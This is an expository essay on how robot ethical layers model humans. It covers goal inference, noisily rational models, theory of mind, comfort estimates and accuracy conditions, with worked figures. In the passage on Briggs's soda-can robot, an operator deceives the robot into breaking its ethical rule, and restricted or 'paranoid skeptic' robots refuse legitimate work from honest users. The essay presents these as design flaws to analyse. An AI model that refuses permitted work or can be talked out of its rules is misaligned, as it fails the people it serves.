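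The arithmetic takes little computation, but the caution reduces the robot's working time. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a common arrangement that stops the robot when someone enters an inner field and, across an outer field, raises its speed steadily with the person's distance. In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such caution on a pick-and-place arm. In 15,000 seconds of simulation with recorded human movements, the arm completed 41 laps under a standard monitor that assumed the person was approaching at a steady 1.6 metres a second. It completed 789 under a controller that used the person's measured acceleration to predict the smallest gap during an emergency stop, although it missed about 7% of the points on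 its path. Some of the gain came from letting the arm swerve slightly, which the standard monitor did not allow.

Including acceleration helps here because an arm stops in about half a second, and in that time an error of 0.2 metres per second squared shifts the prediction by only 2.5 cm. However, the better model provides somewhat less certainty. In tests on a real arm, the predicted gap sometimes fell below the minimum while the arm was still moving towards the person, because the arm could not reverse immediately.

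### Inferring where she is going

Goal inference starts from a list of places a person might be heading for and a probability for each. After every step she takes, Bayes' rule updates the probabilities:

P(goal | all steps so far) ∝ P(latest step | goal) × P(goal | earlier steps)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The robot multiplies the two numbers for each goal, then scales the results so they add up to 1.

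Suppose one person in five who crosses the hall uses the left-hand door, because the builders do. The robot starts with 0.2 for the left door and 0.8 for the canteen. The woman's first step points at the left door. People going there take such a step with probability 0.5 and people going to the canteen with probability 0.15, since some of them wander. The products are 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 and 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12, so the probability of the left door rises to 0.10 / 0.22, or 45%. If she keeps pointing that way and the two likelihoods stay the same, it changes as follows:

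| Steps towards the left door | Probability that she is going there |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 45% |
| 2 | 74% |
| 3 | 90% |

Three steps take a second and a half, just inside the robot's deadline. If her next step pointed at the canteen, the figure would fall back to 74%.

*Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) used this method to let a robot infer which of several tasks its human partner was walking towards. The robot took the most probable task as the answer. That is reasonable for dividing up work, but an ethical layer needs the probabilities themselves. After the woman's first step, the canteen is still her more likely destination, but a 45% chance that she will walk into a room without a floor is a good reason for the robot to move. The Bristol NAO also settled on a single goal, by comparing gaze angles, and did not record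 how close the alternative was.

Computing time is rarely a problem with a short list of goals. *Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics* (2025) reports inference and path prediction running about 547 times a second. Its method also allows for people changing their minds. The simple rule above does not, so it adjusts slowly when someone changes goal. After six steps to the left, the odds on the left door exceed 300 to 1, and the woman would have to take five steps the other way before the canteen became the more probable goal.

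An incomplete list of goals causes a different kind of mistake. If she is going to the fire extinguisher beside the left-hand door and it isn't on the list, the robot has to assign her to one of the doors, and it soon gives a high probability to the left-hand one, which is wrong. Even if the robot predicts her destination correctly, it may not predict what she does there. She may open the door, see the joists and stop.

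### The noisily rational model

The likelihoods of 0.5 and 0.15 have to come from somewhere. Many robots get them from a noisily rational model, in which people usually choose better options but sometimes choose worse ones:

P(action) = exp(β × value of the action) / sum of exp(β × value) over all the actions available

The model takes a list of actions, a value for each and the number β, and outputs a probability for each action. When β is 0, every action is equally likely, and when β is large, the person almost always picks the one with the highest value.

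In the hall, the value of a step can be minus the distance still to go. For someone heading for the left door, a 0.7-metre step leaves 6.0 metres if she takes it towards that door, 6.1 if straight ahead and 6.3 if towards the canteen. The last column of the table shows what the robot would conclude from a single step to the left, starting from the same 20%.

| β (per metre) | Step towards left door | Step straight ahead | Step towards canteen | Robot's estimate after one left step |
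|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 25% |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 45% |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 83% |

If β is low, the robot treats her steps as close to random and learns little from them. A high β makes it take each step as strong evidence, so it may cross the hall because she swerved round a puddle. The effect of β also depends on the scale of the values. A β of 4 with distances in metres is equivalent to 0.04 with distances in centimetres.

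A robot can estimate β while it watches. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a method that updates the goal and β together after each observation. In the paper, β can also be read as the robot's confidence in its model of the person. If the woman is weaving about while reading her phone, or is heading for the extinguisher that isn't on the list, her steps don't fit a walk to either door well. The estimate of β then falls and the forecast spreads out over the hall, so the robot acts more cautiously, closer to how it would if it planned for the worst case. Estimating both takes more computation because the robot has to consider every combination of goal and β.

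Bobu and Scobee (2020) note in *LESS is More* that the formula comes from economic models of choices between separate options, whereas a person can walk along any of infinitely many paths. Suppose the robot lists two nearly identical paths to the left door and one to the canteen, all equally good. The formula gives each path a probability of one third, so the left door gets two thirds only because two of the listed paths lead there. Bobu and Scobee's alternative accounts for how similar the paths are, and it explained people's behaviour better in their user study.

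People also err in consistent directions. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) modelled biases including optimism, short-sightedness and an exaggerated sense of control. An optimist who thinks she can balance along the bare joists will try it every time, but a noisily rational model treats the attempt as a rare slip. In the paper's simulations, a robot that treated a biased person's errors as random could end up with a worse estimate of what she wanted than it had before watching her.

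The model also doesn't specify whose knowledge the values should reflect. Suppose the left-hand room is a short cut to the car park, and nobody has told the woman about the floor. Taking the short cut is worth 1 to her, walking round is worth 0, and falling through the floor is worth −10. If the robot sets β to 1 and uses its own knowledge to enter −10 for the left door, it predicts that about one person in 22,000 will open it, and stays where it is. If it instead enters 1, which is what she believes the door is worth, the same formula gives a 73% chance that she will open it.

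### Theory of mind

To avoid that mistake, the robot needs both its own best estimate of how things are and a description of how the person believes them to be. It predicts her actions from her beliefs and works out the consequences of those actions from its own estimate. To work out what she believes, it needs a record of what she has seen and heard. If it last saw her in the hall at eleven and watched the builders take up the floor at noon, it can infer that she thinks the floor is still there.

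*Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics* (2026) traces theory of mind from 1978 studies of primates through a 1983 test of whether children understand that someone else can hold a false belief. It describes Brian Scassellati's 2002 paper, *Theory of Mind for a Humanoid Robot*, as the first systematic attempt to bring such models into robotics. Winfield distinguishes two ways to build such a model. The robot can apply general rules about people, such as that they avoid holes they can see, or it can run its own decision software with a person's situation and goals as inputs. The Bristol robots mostly simulated themselves and applied simple rules to everyone else.

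Bianco and Ognibene (2019), in *Functional advantages of an adaptive Theory of Mind for robotics*, reviewed seven systems, including Vanderelst and Winfield's Bristol layer. They credited six with some handling of false beliefs. Several used geometry to work out what a person could see from where she stood. None looked for evidence that was missing or out of sight. The reviewers' standard was generous, since they credited the Bristol layer even though it assumed that everyone it met was ignorant of the same things unless it called out and got a reply.

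Recent systems infer what each person believes. In an example from *MindPower* (2025), David leaves a mug on a kitchen table, and Mia puts it in the dishwasher while he is away. When he comes back and looks round, the robot reasons that he wants the mug and thinks it is on the table, so it fetches the mug. *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026) compares the robot's map of objects with its estimate of the person's map. It lists every object that the person seems to think is somewhere else or does not know about, which could include a hole in the floor. The robot then tells the person about the ones that a language model selects as relevant to what they are doing.

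Theory of mind lets the layer properly assess a spoken warning, which is much less intrusive than a robot in the doorway. The layer can predict that the woman will stop once she knows there's no floor in the room. In a simulation based only on motion or goals, calling out "There's no floor in there!" has no effect, because the model has no belief for the warning to correct.

However, a robot's rule for when to speak up has to suit its purpose. The robot in *MindHelper* (2026), which works among simulated people, ignores a false belief until it blocks someone's task. This keeps it from interrupting David about an apple he isn't looking for. In the hall, a robot following the same rule would warn the woman too late, because her false belief doesn't get in her way until she falls. An ethical layer has to predict whether a belief will lead to harm, which means simulating further ahead.

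Keeping a separate world model for each person takes memory and computing power. The object-tracking system ran a language model with 32 billion parameters, chosen because it was small enough to run locally. A belief model's mistakes are also harder to spot than a motion model's. The robot may decide that the woman knows about the floor because she walked past a warning sign, when in fact she was looking at her phone. Or it may warn the builder who took the floor up and so already knows. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) deals with users and robots that disagree about the state of the world. The robot may have the false belief, for example if the builders relaid the floor while the robot was charging.

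### Comfort, stress and emotion

All the models so far help the layer keep the woman from falling, but they don't help it predict how she will feel about being stopped. A machine that rushes at her and blocks a doorway may frighten her, or embarrass her in front of colleagues. If the ethical rules count fear or distress as harm, the layer has to predict them too.

A model of a person's feelings can use her facial expression, posture and tone of voice, along with the robot's distance and speed. It produces an estimate of how she feels, or a penalty to add to the robot's plan. Bianco and Ognibene describe a system by Görür and colleagues that estimates a partner's emotions partly from facial expressions and allows for the possibility that the partner doesn't want help. Another system, by Devin and colleagues, has a planner that includes people's discomfort among the things it tries to keep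 low. Designers of factory workstations have begun to treat workers' feelings as a safety issue. *A novel human-centred approach using Axiomatic Design and Kansei engineering* divides the requirements for a shared workstation into physical and cognitive ones.

Markkula and Dogar (2022), in *Models of human behavior for human-robot interaction and automated driving*, offer a way to model comfort without reading faces. They distinguish everything a person can do and still achieve her task from the narrower range of what she would choose to do. A robot that pushes her out of the narrower range makes the interaction less satisfying or efficient, and pushing her out of the wider range may put her in danger. If the robot goes to the left-hand door slowly and stops well short of her, she has to change her route but not jump aside.

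Despite the Bristol proposal to simulate emotions, Winfield states that the group's robots neither have nor model them.

Estimating a person's discomfort can take as little computation as checking a distance, though reading her face needs cameras and trained software. Checking the estimate is harder than making it. The robot can detect a motion model's error within seconds, when the person turns out to be somewhere else, but it may never find out how she felt. It could see her frown at an email and conclude that its approach is upsetting her. If the ethical layer weighs comfort against safety, the robot might then hold back and let her open the door. A layer that ranks safety strictly above comfort, as the Bristol rules ranked safety above obedience, would use the estimate only to choose between ways of stopping her.

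### Models that respond to the robot

Most of these models come in two versions. A purely predictive model gives the same forecast whatever the robot does, while a responsive one also takes the robot's planned action as input and forecasts what the person will do if the robot carries it out. Markkula and Dogar treat inferring a person's state from her actions and predicting her reactions as separate uses of human models.

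An ethical layer that can intervene needs a model in which the person responds to the robot, at least a little. If the robot simulates standing in front of the left-hand door and its model only extends the woman's path at constant speed, she walks straight into it, and the robot predicts that stepping in would cause a collision. The Bristol rule that a person stops half a metre from the robot is about the simplest responsive model possible, and without it the Bristol robot would have had no reason to intercept anyone. Worst-case bounds are an exception, because the circle already covers every reaction she could have at walking speed.

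Ordinary navigation raises the same issue. *DynoSLAM* (2026) reports that constant-speed forecasts often show people colliding where real people would curve round each other. A robot that relies on these forecasts will brake or swerve unnecessarily. *Modeling Cooperative Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (2017) inferred each pedestrian's goal and then predicted the movements of the pedestrians and the robot together, so that each could make room for the others. *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (2026) tested both approaches with the same participants. The robots' methods ranged from not perceiving people at all, to constant-speed forecasts, to a neural network that treats the robot as another member of the crowd and a planner that computes the robot's and people's paths jointly.

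Responsive models need more computation because the layer has to make a new forecast for each option. The first Bristol robot compared about 30 actions at a time, so it would have needed about 30 forecasts of the person instead of one. Responsive models can also predict the wrong reaction. If the model assumes that people always make room, the robot may rely on the woman to stop when she hasn't noticed it.

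How the woman in the hall reacts depends on what she expects the robot to do. Winfield observes that a care robot would probably have some model of the elderly person it looks after, while that person would have no model of the robot, or a mistaken one. The woman may take the robot in the doorway for a cleaning machine and walk round it.

### The six kinds side by side

| Kind of model | What goes in | What comes out | Cost to compute | Typical mistake at the two doors |
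|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant speed | Last two positions | One straight path | Almost none | Misses a late turn towards the left door, or blocks someone about to turn away |
| Worst-case bounds | Position and an assumed top speed | Everywhere she could reach | Almost none, but the robot loses working time | Guards the door against everyone, yet fails if she runs |
| Goal inference | Her steps, a list of destinations and how common each is | A probability for each destination | Low for a short list | Assigns her to a door when she wants the fire extinguisher |
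| Noisily rational | Possible actions, their values and β | A probability for each action | Moderate, growing with the number of actions, goals and values of β | Assumes she knows about the floor and will avoid it |
| Theory of mind | What she has seen, heard and said, as well as her movements | What she wants and believes, and what she will do as a result | High, with a separate world for each person | Warns the builder, or assumes the woman read the sign |
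| Comfort, stress and emotion | Distance and speed of approach, face, posture or voice | An estimate of how she feels, or a cost for each plan | Low for distance rules, high for reading faces | Takes a frown at her phone for fear of the robot and holds back |

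## How detailed the human model has to be

Vanderelst and Winfield claim that the human model should match the robot's complexity and its domain, which gives designers a way to choose among these models. These are separate requirements, because a simple robot can work in a complex domain and vice versa. For example, a hospital trolley that can only drive or stop may meet anyone who comes through the door, while a surgical robot with many joints may work with a single trained team.

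### Matching the robot: the score-gap condition

An ethical layer uses its human model to score actions, so an error in the model does no harm unless it changes which action comes first. Let g be the true gap in score between the best action and the second-best, and let e be the largest error in any action's predicted score. At worst, the model underrates the best action by e and overrates its closest rival by e, which narrows the gap by 2e. The best action is therefore certain to come first if

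e < g / 2

A model can fail this condition and still rank the actions correctly. For instance, if it overrates every action by the same amount, the order stays the same, however large the error.

The woman in the factory hall may walk into the room without a floor. Each of the robot's options has a score, which is the percentage chance that she stays out if the robot chooses it. The figures are invented.

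| Robot's option | True score | Crude model | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay where it is | 10 | 40 | 14 |
| Stand in front of the door | 90 | 60 | 84 |
| Call out a warning | 80 | (not needed) | 86 |

How accurate the human model has to be depends on what the robot can do, even when the woman and the hall stay the same. A robot that can only drive has the first two options, which are 80 points apart, so errors have to stay below 40. The crude model is off by 30 points on each and correctly sends the robot to the door. If the robot can also speak, the gap falls to 10 points and errors have to stay below 5. The better model is off by at most 6, but it wrongly ranks the warning first, and ten more people in every hundred would then walk into the room.

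The more actions a robot can choose from, the smaller the gap between the top two scores usually is. If scores are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 100, the average gap for n actions is 100 / (n + 1). With four actions, as in Winfield's example of the hole, that is 20 points, so errors of up to 10 points are tolerable. With the first Bristol robot's thirty actions, the gap is about 3 points, and the limit falls to 1.6. Occasionally, a new action widens the gap because it is far better than all the others.

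The number of actions makes the problem look worse than it is, though. Many of those thirty actions were drives to neighbouring points on a grid, and choosing the second-best of two neighbours makes almost no difference. If every score is within e of its true value, a robot that picks the wrong action loses at most 2e, however many actions it has. A designer who can accept a loss of two points therefore needs every score to be right to within one point.

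Giving a robot a new kind of action requires a more detailed human model than giving it a new version of an existing action, because the outcome depends on different facts about people. Standing in the doorway works if the woman stops for obstacles, but a warning works only if she hears, understands and believes it. The robots in the shell game needed an extra assumption about trust once they could point.

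Designers seldom know the true gap, but a robot can check the predicted one. If the top action's predicted lead is more than 2e, that action is the best. Vanderelst and Winfield's layer enforces an action only if it scores 0.2 higher than the next best, which works as a check of this kind as long as every score is off by less than 0.1. But the layer does not step in when the lead is smaller, even if someone is walking into danger.

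### More goals need a better model

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards, has a more general version of this idea. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Grimm, Barreto and colleagues argued that an agent should learn a model suited to the use it will make of it, not one that predicts everything. A model in their sense gives the reward and the probable next state for each action, and a planner uses it to work out how good a state is:

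value of a state = expected reward now + γ × expected value of the next state

Here γ is a number from 0 up to but not including 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The calculation needs a policy (a rule for choosing actions) and a function that assigns a value to each possible next state. Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and functions if the calculation gives the same result with either model, however else the models differ.

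Grimm and colleagues proved that adding policies or functions can only shrink the set of models that are equivalent to the true one, until only the true model is left. In a world with 10 states and 4 actions, the table of transition probabilities can vary in 360 independent ways if there are no requirements. By their formula, at most 200 of these remain if the model has to be right for four independent policies and five independent functions, and none remain if there are ten functions.

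In an ethical layer, the functions correspond roughly to what the evaluation module scores. If it scores only the woman's distance from danger, a model in which the robot annoys her is equivalent to one in which she is grateful to it, provided both predict that she stops in the same place. If it also scores her distress, the two models are no longer equivalent. "The robot's complexity" therefore has to include its ethical rules as well as its joints, and a designer who adds a rule may need a more detailed human model for a robot that moves exactly as before.

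Grimm and colleagues also compared models trained for value equivalence with models trained to predict the next state, using small test problems such as finding a way through four rooms and balancing a pole on a cart. Training for value equivalence generally led to better decisions, especially when the models had to be small. A robot with limited memory might likewise do better with a human model that is accurate at doorways and vague elsewhere than with one that has the lowest average error over all of a person's steps.

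The saving shrinks as a robot takes on more jobs. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment, even if nobody built one in. Their agents receive goals made up of as many as n steps, and succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. If an action leads from one state to another with true probability P, the agent's choices alone are enough to estimate P with an error of at most

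√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof gives the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose a robot has to block someone's path 20 times, and must commit with its first action to one of two goals, either that she stops for it at most 12 times or that she stops more than 12 times. A competent robot picks the likelier one. Repeating the choice with 13, 14 and so on instead of 12 shows where the robot switches, and so how likely she is to stop.

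If she really stops 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, the estimate is within 20 percentage points for goals of 10 steps, 6 points for 100 steps and 2 points for 1,000. Richens and colleagues also tested the method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered model still became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

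A second theorem in the paper covers agents that must meet every goal with their next action. Such an agent can be optimal while its choices reveal nothing about the transition probabilities, so it needs no world model. Together, the two theorems support the idea that a robot with a few short tasks can manage with a much less detailed model than a general-purpose robot needs.

These results give weaker support for relying on a capable robot's knowledge of people. If a person faints in one encounter in a thousand, the error bound for 100-step goals is about half a percentage point, nearly five times the probability of fainting. The robot could therefore be very competent without having learned whether people ever faint, which is the kind of event a safety system exists to handle. The proof also assumes that every state can be reached from every other, but a person who falls through a floor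 may never recover.

It also assumes that the agent can see the whole state of its environment, but no robot can see a person's beliefs. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to partly hidden environments and to agents that choose at random, provided δ is below one half. The extension needs goals that refer to the true state of the world. If goals refer only to what the agent observes, the agent can be optimal without knowing the hidden state. A robot may therefore be able to ignore the woman's state of mind if its goal is to keep her on one side of a door, but the goal of not frightening her refers to her fear, which is hidden.

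### Matching the domain: where accuracy counts

According to Markkula and Dogar, the more the success of an interaction depends on some aspect of human behaviour, the more accurately the model has to reproduce that aspect. By success they mean safety, performance and the person's satisfaction.

Two earlier experiments, in which a person and a robot shared a household task, illustrate how the detail needed depends on the task. When they made tea, it mattered how quickly the person understood what the robot's movements were for. A model of the person's arms would have made no difference, because people handled the objects in whatever way suited them. When they unloaded a dish rack, they had to pass objects to each other, and a model of limb movement was essential for doing this smoothly. Both tasks could take place in one kitchen with the same person, so designers have to decide how detailed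 the model should be for each task, not for a domain as broad as "household kitchen".

Markkula and Dogar's distinction between what people can do (the feasible envelope) and what they would choose to do (the narrower preferred envelope) also lowers the accuracy a model needs. The feasible envelope excludes anything that would take superhuman reactions. A model does not have to predict a person's exact path, as long as the predicted path lies inside her real envelope. If the robot leaves the woman room to pass on its right and she would have been just as happy to pass on its left, the forecast may be wrong but the encounter still goes well.

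With the Bristol NAO's safety formula, the model of the human has to be much more accurate when the person is close to the dangerous table. If she stops 25 cm from it and the model is off by 10 cm, her safety score can be wrong by 0.23. A metre from the table, the same error changes the score by about 0.001. The evaluation rule also makes the result particularly sensitive to small errors around one distance. Suppose the robot has an order it can safely obey. If the model predicts that the person will stop 35 cm from the table, obeying scores 0.73. If it predicts 37 cm, her safety score passes the threshold of 0.75 and obeying scores 1.75. Those two centimetres matter because of where the designers put the threshold, and with a smoother rule the model could be cruder.

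It is easy to see what mattered in a finished experiment, but not what will matter in a new one. Markkula and Dogar therefore treat finding the sensitive aspects of human behaviour as a separate research question for each setting. Where a robot takes over something that people already do with each other, Markkula and Dogar suggest asking how far one aspect of human behaviour could be simplified before the outcome changed noticeably. The answer is only a hypothesis, which researchers can test by removing that part of the human model and observing whether simulated or real interactions get worse.

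How much of this work is worth doing depends on how serious a mistake would be. A wrong model in a domestic experiment may mean some dissatisfied participants and another round of design, while on a road it may leave someone with no safe option. The answer can also vary by task within a single domain, as Markkula and Dogar argue by comparing following a car with merging into traffic. A neural network trained on human behaviour may predict people well on average, but its designers still can't tell whether it is good enough until they know which aspects of behaviour it has to get right.

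Interpreted this way, a model matches its domain if it covers whatever the domain turns out to be sensitive to, so the matching claim is hard to dispute. The claim is also less reassuring than it sounds, because researchers have less to investigate in a narrow domain, but what they find may still be complicated.

### Briggs's soda-can robot

In *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, Briggs (2012) imagined a robot with about as small a domain as possible. It works in a room with a few towers of soda cans in different colours and knocks them down on request. Its only ethical rule is not to knock down a tower that doesn't belong to its operator. The operator wants the red tower destroyed, but it is the only one he doesn't own, and its owner is away.

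The first version, M1, refuses when he tells it to knock down the red tower. But it also accepts simple driving commands, so he turns it to face the tower and tells it to go straight. M1 drives into the cans because it has no rule that going straight can knock a tower down. The fault is in its model of the world, not its model of people, and an ethical layer that simulated the movement could have caught it. Briggs points out that the designer would also have to cover a red tower hidden behind another, or a neighbouring tower that topples into it. The number of cases grows quickly if the robot can also move towers, throw things or repaint the cans.

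Once the designer has fixed this, the operator starts to lie. The next version, GI-1 (short for "gullible idiot"), believes whatever he says. This is a common assumption in dialogue systems, whose users normally want the system to succeed. When the operator tells GI-1 that its sensor is faulty and that the tower in front of it is really green, it knocks the tower down.

GI-2 can test its own sensors and trusts them over anything it hears, so this trick no longer works. The operator then says that the owner gave him the red tower just before the experiment. No sensor can detect who owns a tower, so GI-2 can't check the claim, and it knocks the tower down too.

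The designer next tries making the robot suspicious. GI/PS-1, in which "PS" stands for "paranoid skeptic", believes the operator until he orders something unethical, and after that believes nothing he says. A dishonest operator can't fool it, but honest users can't use it for long either, because sooner or later they forget which tower is whose and give a forbidden order. The robot then ignores every attempt to explain the mistake.

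To work with honest people and resist dishonest ones, the robot has to tell a mistake from a deliberate violation. Briggs says it would need to establish that the operator knows the rule, realises his command will destroy the forbidden tower, and wants it carried out anyway. One way to find out is to question him. When he says "go straight", the robot can object that this would knock down the red tower, and someone who had forgotten will apologise. But the answers come from the person whose honesty is in doubt, so the robot needs some way to judge them. Briggs had no complete solution, but he pointed to research by Bridewell and Isaac on a similar problem, in which doctors have to decide whether a patient asking for painkillers is telling the truth.

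This thought experiment doesn't show how often real operators lie, but it refutes the matching claim if "complexity" means degrees of freedom and "domain" means a place and a task. The robot has a few movements, a few towers and one rule, yet its designer must model beliefs and intentions. Better prediction of movement would not help, because going straight is harmless if the tower belongs to the operator and forbidden if it doesn't.

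A defender of the claim can reply that the robot is complex because it accepts any English sentence as evidence. The story about the gift, for example, concerns a conversation before the experiment that the robot did not witness. The robot's domain therefore includes anything people can tell it about, however small the room. This reply works only if what a robot can be told counts as part of its complexity, and Vanderelst and Winfield did not count it.

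### Mindreading as part of moral judgement

In Briggs's example, the robot needs to understand the operator's mind so that its ethical reasoning starts from correct information. Bello and Bringsjord argue in *On How to Build a Moral Machine* (2013) that moral judgement itself needs such an understanding. They say that any machine that makes moral judgements has to use concepts such as free will, personhood and moral agency, and that philosophers have not agreed on what these are. They therefore doubt that anyone will build a machine that always does the right thing and can also explain itself in terms people understand.

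They propose to start from the concepts ordinary people use and how the human mind produces them. Mindreading, also called theory of mind, is an important part of this. As a case study, they took people's intuitions about the self and about who caused an outcome. They hypothesised that much of the disagreement in these intuitions comes from how mindreading interacts with the organisation of concepts in the mind. To explore this, they extended an existing computer model of mindreading with constraints from a psychological theory of how the mind represents near and distant things.

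In an ethical layer, this puts a model of the human mind in the evaluation module as well as the simulation module. The strength of the argument depends on the layer's rules. A layer needs no concept of intention or blame to apply a rule against letting anyone come within a metre of a hole. But if the rule is to obey an order unless the person giving it means harm, the layer needs a concept of intention to represent what it is checking, however small its domain. Bello and Bringsjord would probably say that a layer with only the rule about the hole makes no moral judgements. Its designer might agree and still be satisfied with a robot that keeps people out of holes.

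### Restricting who can instruct the robot

The domain-limited view has a practical answer to Briggs, which is to limit what people can tell the robot so that they can't lie to it. The NAO in Vanderelst and Winfield's main experiments listened only for its two orders, so nobody could tell it that its sensors were faulty or that the danger had moved. A soda-can robot with a similarly short list of commands would be immune to the tricks that defeated GI-1 and GI-2, even without a model of deception. It would still need to simulate its driving commands to avoid the trick that defeated M1.

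Limiting who can give the robot instructions helps less than limiting what they can tell it. The liar in Briggs's story is the robot's own operator, so a password would let him in. It would be more useful to let only a tower's owner transfer it, through a register that the operator can't edit. With Arkin's proposed "responsibility adviser", as Briggs describes it, an operator could override the ethical governor after entering credentials, and the system would record who had done so. That may deter a dishonest operator, but it does not prevent the harm.

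These restrictions make the robot less useful and sometimes less safe. Sensors fail and people give things away, but the restricted robot can't act on an honest operator's report of either. It may refuse legitimate work or, if a faulty sensor makes the red tower look green, destroy the tower despite the operator's warning. It would also ignore a bystander who shouts that there's a child behind it, unless the designer included that warning. The Bristol robot, which let a person walk on after she answered "ok, understood", would have to block even people who know what they are doing.

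Somebody also has to keep the register and the list of authorised people up to date, so part of the work moves from the robot to the organisation that runs it. People can deceive a robot without speaking. For example, anyone who discovers that it leaves its post to rescue people can lure it away by walking towards a hole.

### Computing time as a limit on detail

Even a designer who knows exactly which details matter may not be able to afford them all. If the layer runs its simulations one after another, a decision takes

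number of actions × number of versions of the person × time for one simulation

The first Bristol robot simulated thirty actions with one version of the person in half a second. A more detailed model might allow for three possible goals and for the person either knowing or not knowing about the danger. That makes six versions and 180 simulations, which would take three seconds at the same speed. In that time, the woman in the factory hall walks more than four metres. The robot there has 1.8 seconds to decide, so the more detailed model's better forecast would arrive too late to use.

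A larger repertoire therefore leaves less time to run the human model and can require that model to be more accurate. Faster processors and running the simulations in parallel both help. Otherwise, the designer has to simplify the model of the person or consider fewer actions. With five actions and six versions of the person, the robot again runs thirty simulations in half a second. Vanderelst and Winfield recommend a short list of actions. They cite Donoso, Collins and Koechlin, whose model of human reasoning fitted best when it assumed that people weigh no more than two or three strategies at once. But a short list can leave out the best action, and the robot then can't choose it, however accurate its human model is.

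Briggs feared that a robot checking every way its operator might be tricking it would become too slow to do its job. He suggested giving the robot a measure of its trust in each operator and using that to set how much it checks. This saves time with operators who have behaved well so far, but it also gives them the best chance of deceiving the robot.

Another way to save time is to compute predictions in advance. Vanderelst and Winfield's preprint describes a layer that looks up the stored outcome of an action instead of simulating it, which probably takes less computation. Designers could run a slow, detailed human model before the robot goes into service and store its predictions. This is practical in a narrow domain, because a robot that meets the same few situations every day needs a fairly short table. If a situation is not in the table, the robot has no prediction, whereas a simulation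 can still produce one.

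## What errors in the human model do to the robot's choices

A robot can use a model of a person to predict what she will do from what she wants, or to infer what she wants from what she does. The same flaw in the model may do little harm in one use and a lot in the other.

A robot that wrongly predicts where a person will move soon discovers the error by measuring her position again. A wrong conclusion about her wishes can last much longer, because the robot may store it and act on it the next day in a different room.

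The Bristol layers inferred only where the person was going and took her other preferences as given. A layer that has to learn which risks someone accepts, or how much help she wants, depends far more on inference.

### How a small error can produce the wrong goal

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how accurate a human model must be for a robot to infer correctly what people want. The paper represents what a person wants as one or more numbers, θ, such as the value she puts on reaching a place. The human model gives the probability of each action for each possible θ. The robot watches the person act and picks the θ that makes her actions most probable. The inference error is the squared distance between this estimate and the true θ.

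They measure the error in the model itself by its divergence from the person:

D = sum over actions of P(action | person) × ln[ P(action | person) / P(action | model) ]

D is 0 if the model gives every action its true probability. If the woman steps left 60% of the time and right 40%, and the model gives each 50%, D is about 0.02. If she steps left 90% of the time, D for the same model is about 0.37. If she does something the model rules out, D is infinite.

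Their first result is discouraging. It applies to actions that vary continuously, like the direction of a step. Take any human model, any set of observed actions and any limit on D, however small. There is always a possible person whose D stays below the limit in every situation, and for whom each observed action was the likeliest one, yet the robot's inference about her is badly wrong:

‖θ̃ − θ*‖² > ½ × the largest squared distance between any two values of θ

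Here θ̃ is the robot's estimate and θ* is the truth.

In their example, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1. Her θ also lies between 0 and 1, and the model assumes that people with a high θ prefer high numbers. The robot sees her choose 1 and infers that θ is close to 1. But suppose the model leaves out that people with a θ below 0.001 find each number in a tiny interval around 1 a billion times more attractive. Her choice is then strong evidence that θ is close to 0, and the robot is as wrong as it could be. Narrowing the interval makes D arbitrarily small, because she hardly ever chooses a number inside it.

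Such a person is unlikely to exist, since her quirk sits exactly where the robot happened to look. But the example shows that no guarantee can rest on the size of the model's error alone, because it also requires an assumption about how people behave.

The second result supplies one, called strong log-concavity. For each action, plot the logarithm of its probability against θ. The curve must form a single hill that bends downwards everywhere at a rate of at least c. An action that becomes less likely as θ rises therefore can't become more likely again as θ rises further. If this holds for both the person and the model, then

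expected ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2 / c) × average D

The average covers only the situations the person actually gets into, so errors about situations she never meets don't count. If c is 1, an average D of 0.02 limits the typical error in θ to about 0.2, and an average D of 0.37 limits it to about 0.86. If c is only 0.1, the limit for the model with a D of 0.02 rises to 0.63. When c is small, people who want different things behave almost alike. Their behavior then gives the robot little evidence of what they want, and a small flaw in its model can outweigh that evidence.

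Ordinary behaviour can break the condition. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid where going up is the best move if θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not if it is between 4 and 6. They warn that someone who relies on the limit when the condition fails could make a disastrous inference without noticing.

They also calculated how large D can get if a person cares less about later rewards than the model assumes. The maximum is proportional to the gap between her discount factor and the model's, so halving the gap halves the maximum. But the maximum can be very high even when the gap is small. With five actions, rewards of up to 3, and discount factors of 0.98 in the model and 0.97 for the person, the formula allows a D of 500. A designer can use the formula to see that better models help, but not to judge whether a particular model is good enough.

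### Tests with simulated and real players

Hong and colleagues first tested the relationship on three 8-by-4 grids. A simulated person could stop at a waypoint worth 1 or take a more dangerous route past lava to a goal worth 3, and 30% of her moves went in a direction she had not chosen. The robot had to infer the goal's value, choosing among 64 candidates between 1 and 4. It assumed she was noisily rational, but she either underestimated the risk of slipping or was short-sighted. As her bias grew, D and the inference error both grew, but the error grew less than proportionally.

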